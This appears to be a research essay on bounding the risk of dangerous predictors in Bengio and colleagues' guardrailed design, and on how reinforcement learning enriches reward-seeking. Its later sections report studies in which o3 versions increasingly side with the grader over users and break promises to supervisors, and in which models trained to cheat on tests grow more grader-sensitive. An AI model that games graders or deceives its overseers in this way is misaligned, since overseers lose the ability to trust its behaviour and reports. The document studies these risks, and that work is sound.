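A constant predictor has a high loss, so training would soon move away from it. It still matters for the theorem because R is the largest dangerous fraction in any band, so one bad band at high loss can make C × R useless even for runs that end at low loss. A sharper version of the theorem avoids this by bounding each band separately and weighting each bound by how often training is in that band. Low-loss predictors with a narrower blind spot, such as one for gradual manipulation, would remain a problem.

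Bengio and colleagues reply that the loss also penalises inconsistency. To stay consistent, a predictor that underestimates the harm of manipulation has to do so across paraphrases of the same question, and its answers must fit with everything else it predicts about people. Any conflicts should raise its loss. The increase depends on how often training includes the relevant queries, so an error that is rarely tested might add almost nothing to the loss.

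Bengio and colleagues make a similar reply about a predictor with a hidden goal. Their design includes a second component that proposes explanations in ordinary language, and the predictor estimates how likely each step is to be true. A hidden goal would have to show up in these explanations or produce a pattern of errors that the explanations do not support. But they accept that a network could hold knowledge that it cannot express as statements in ordinary language.

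### Why training might not favour them

The argument that C is small depends on consequence-invariant training, a rule that no part of training may reward or penalise a predictor for what would happen if people used its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. For example, training may penalise a forecast of a bank run for differing from the posterior, but it may not favour a forecast because publishing it would calm depositors. The rule also covers the choice of which version to keep, so a company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break it.

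Bengio and colleagues argue that without a reward for consequences, nothing in training directly steers the search toward the few predictors that would cause H. They compare these predictors to needles in a haystack, which a search can find reliably only if it gets a signal that it is getting closer.

The formal version of the rule uses symmetry. If swapping possible futures leaves the past and the prior unchanged, training must treat a predictor the same way as its counterpart after the swap. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published forecasts influence the direction. Swapping up and down turns a predictor that steers the number towards +5 into one that steers it towards −5, so training cannot favour either.

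Training can still favour both kinds despite this symmetry. If some property that lowers the loss also made predictors better at steering, training could make both kinds a billion times more common. The symmetry also does not protect against steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this limitation and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. The rule therefore removes one likely cause of a large C but does not quantify C.

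Accidental enrichment is still possible, because the optimiser responds to features such as gradient size and loss curvature, and dangerous predictors might happen to share a feature that it favours. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of this enrichment to grow roughly in proportion to the number of errors that must be coordinated. With 10,000 errors and a proportionality constant of 1, C could be as large as e^10,000, or about 10^4,343. The bound would still be tiny if R were 10^(−20,000), but it would be too large to rule anything out if R were 10^(−850).

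Very large accidental enrichment occurs in simple models. Gradient descent on Chen and El Alaoui's linear classifiers reliably finds solutions from an exponentially small part of the solution set, and some algorithms for the perceptron with ±1 weights find rare clusters of solutions. Neither method rewards consequences. The solutions they favour happen to generalise well, but the same effect could favour dangerous solutions if those had the property that training favours.

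A simpler result needs no assumption about enrichment, so readers can use it even if they doubt that C is small. If the predictor approaches the ideal posterior as training continues, and the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, then the trained predictor becomes safe in the limit. But this result does not establish how much training is enough, and the predictor could be dangerous at any point before then.

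Even with the ideal posterior, answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by less than the guardrail's threshold can together raise them by more, so the total needs a separate check. If the threshold is 0.01 and each of 1,000 answers adds 0.005, the total could be 5, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 148. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that the total stays below the chosen limit, and suggest that a developer could divide a fixed risk budget among the answers.

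### Testing the bound

Bengio and colleagues say neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice, but they propose a way to look for evidence that R is large. Researchers would train many predictors from independent starting weights and record their losses. They would then search for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands, especially the bands where training usually ends. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small.

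By the 3/*n* rule for repeated training runs, showing by sampling alone that R is below 10⁻²⁰ would require researchers to test about 3 × 10²⁰ predictors from every band and find none dangerous. They would also need a reliable test for danger. Bengio and colleagues conclude that certifying a small R would require structural arguments or carefully calibrated sampling.

The sampling also has to follow the initialisation distribution, which almost never produces a network with a low loss. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability of drawing a network from the region around the trained Pythia 31M at about 10^(−360,000,000). R is a ratio of two volumes that may both be that small. Bengio and colleagues mention methods that estimate the density of states, such as the Wang–Landau algorithm, and noisy random walks like those used to estimate the local learning coefficient. The Wang–Landau algorithm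 is far too slow for a full language model.

Searching trained predictors for dangerous ones is easier, but it doesn't measure R. If many of them are dangerous, C × R must be large, but R could still be small if training made dangerous predictors more common than they are in the band. Deliberately searching for dangerous networks can show that they exist, but not what fraction of the band they fill.

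Bengio and colleagues suggest another test for enrichment, in which researchers would choose a harmless property as a substitute for danger and compare predictors with similar losses. They would check whether the gradients, the curvature or the optimiser's internal state predict which ones have the property. A strong prediction would mean that information available during training could enrich the property. A failure to predict would be weaker evidence, because the researchers might have checked the wrong features, and the substitute might behave differently from real danger.

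The design does not start training from a pretrained language model, which has already learned from text full of human goals. If it did, the initialisation distribution would cover only small variations of that model, and dangerous predictors might make up a much larger fraction of the distribution. Bengio and colleagues still think experiments that start from a pretrained model could provide useful evidence.

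### What reinforcement learning changes

The argument does not cover reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the effects of its outputs. This training breaks the rule on consequences and provides the signal that Bengio and colleagues' predictor is meant to lack. Under such training, C could be large even if dangerous models were extremely rare at the start.

*Physics of RL* explores this possibility with a toy model of reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to get a high reward instead of simply doing the task. However rare this reasoning is at first, it can dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of starting probability against task diversity. Each tenfold reduction in the starting probability therefore multiplies the diversity needed by about the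 same constant factor.

Repeated small advantages can overcome a very low starting probability. If each update raises the odds of reward-seeking by 1 per cent, reward-seeking that starts at a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would make up half of all answers after about 4,600 updates. However, reinforcement learning can usually reinforce only what the model actually does, and a behaviour this rare would almost certainly not appear in a billion answers. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also emphasises the starting point, because reinforcement learning can have "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which an early lead tends to grow.

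These toy models describe how often a single model shows a behaviour, while R and C describe fractions of a population of models. A starting probability that is small in one sense may not be small in the other. For example, if every model seeks reward in one answer out of a thousand, each model shows the behaviour rarely, but the fraction of models that show it is 100%.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking during the training of OpenAI's o3. A reward-seeker behaves just like an honest model whenever the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards the intended behaviour, so observing the model is not enough to tell the two apart. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

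Researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write the code that their grader supposedly prefers, they are following the grader instead of the users. If the documents changed only the models' beliefs about the grader, the result would be ambiguous, because a model might infer that users want the same thing.

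The documents described what the grader and the users preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens. Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

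They then tested versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The preferences concerned three matters of code style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training.

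In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing a coding task. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
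|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version often kept its promise only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but it matters less for the difference between two copies with similar documents.

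Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests for a higher reward. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Training on one way of gaming a grader made the model more sensitive to the grader's preferences in general.

These results show that reinforcement learning can make an unwanted trait much stronger without anyone intending it, but they do not give a value for C. The o3 versions come from a single training run and were not matched for loss, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. To estimate enrichment, researchers would have to compare the fraction of reward-seekers among models from many independent runs with the fraction among untrained networks in the same loss band.

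Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework measures the training pressures behind these changes, and the researchers tested it on several models and training methods. Variety in the training tasks, the factor in the toy model of *Physics of RL*, may be one such pressure.

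The variety of training environments could affect which strategies a model learns. Suppose a model trains on 100,000 tasks, divided equally among ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn a reward on at most 10,000 tasks, while reward-seeking can help on all 100,000. If the tasks are instead divided equally among 1,000 environments, each trick can help on at most 100, but reward-seeking can still help on all of them. Using more environments therefore makes narrow tricks harder to learn without making reward-seeking harder to learn.
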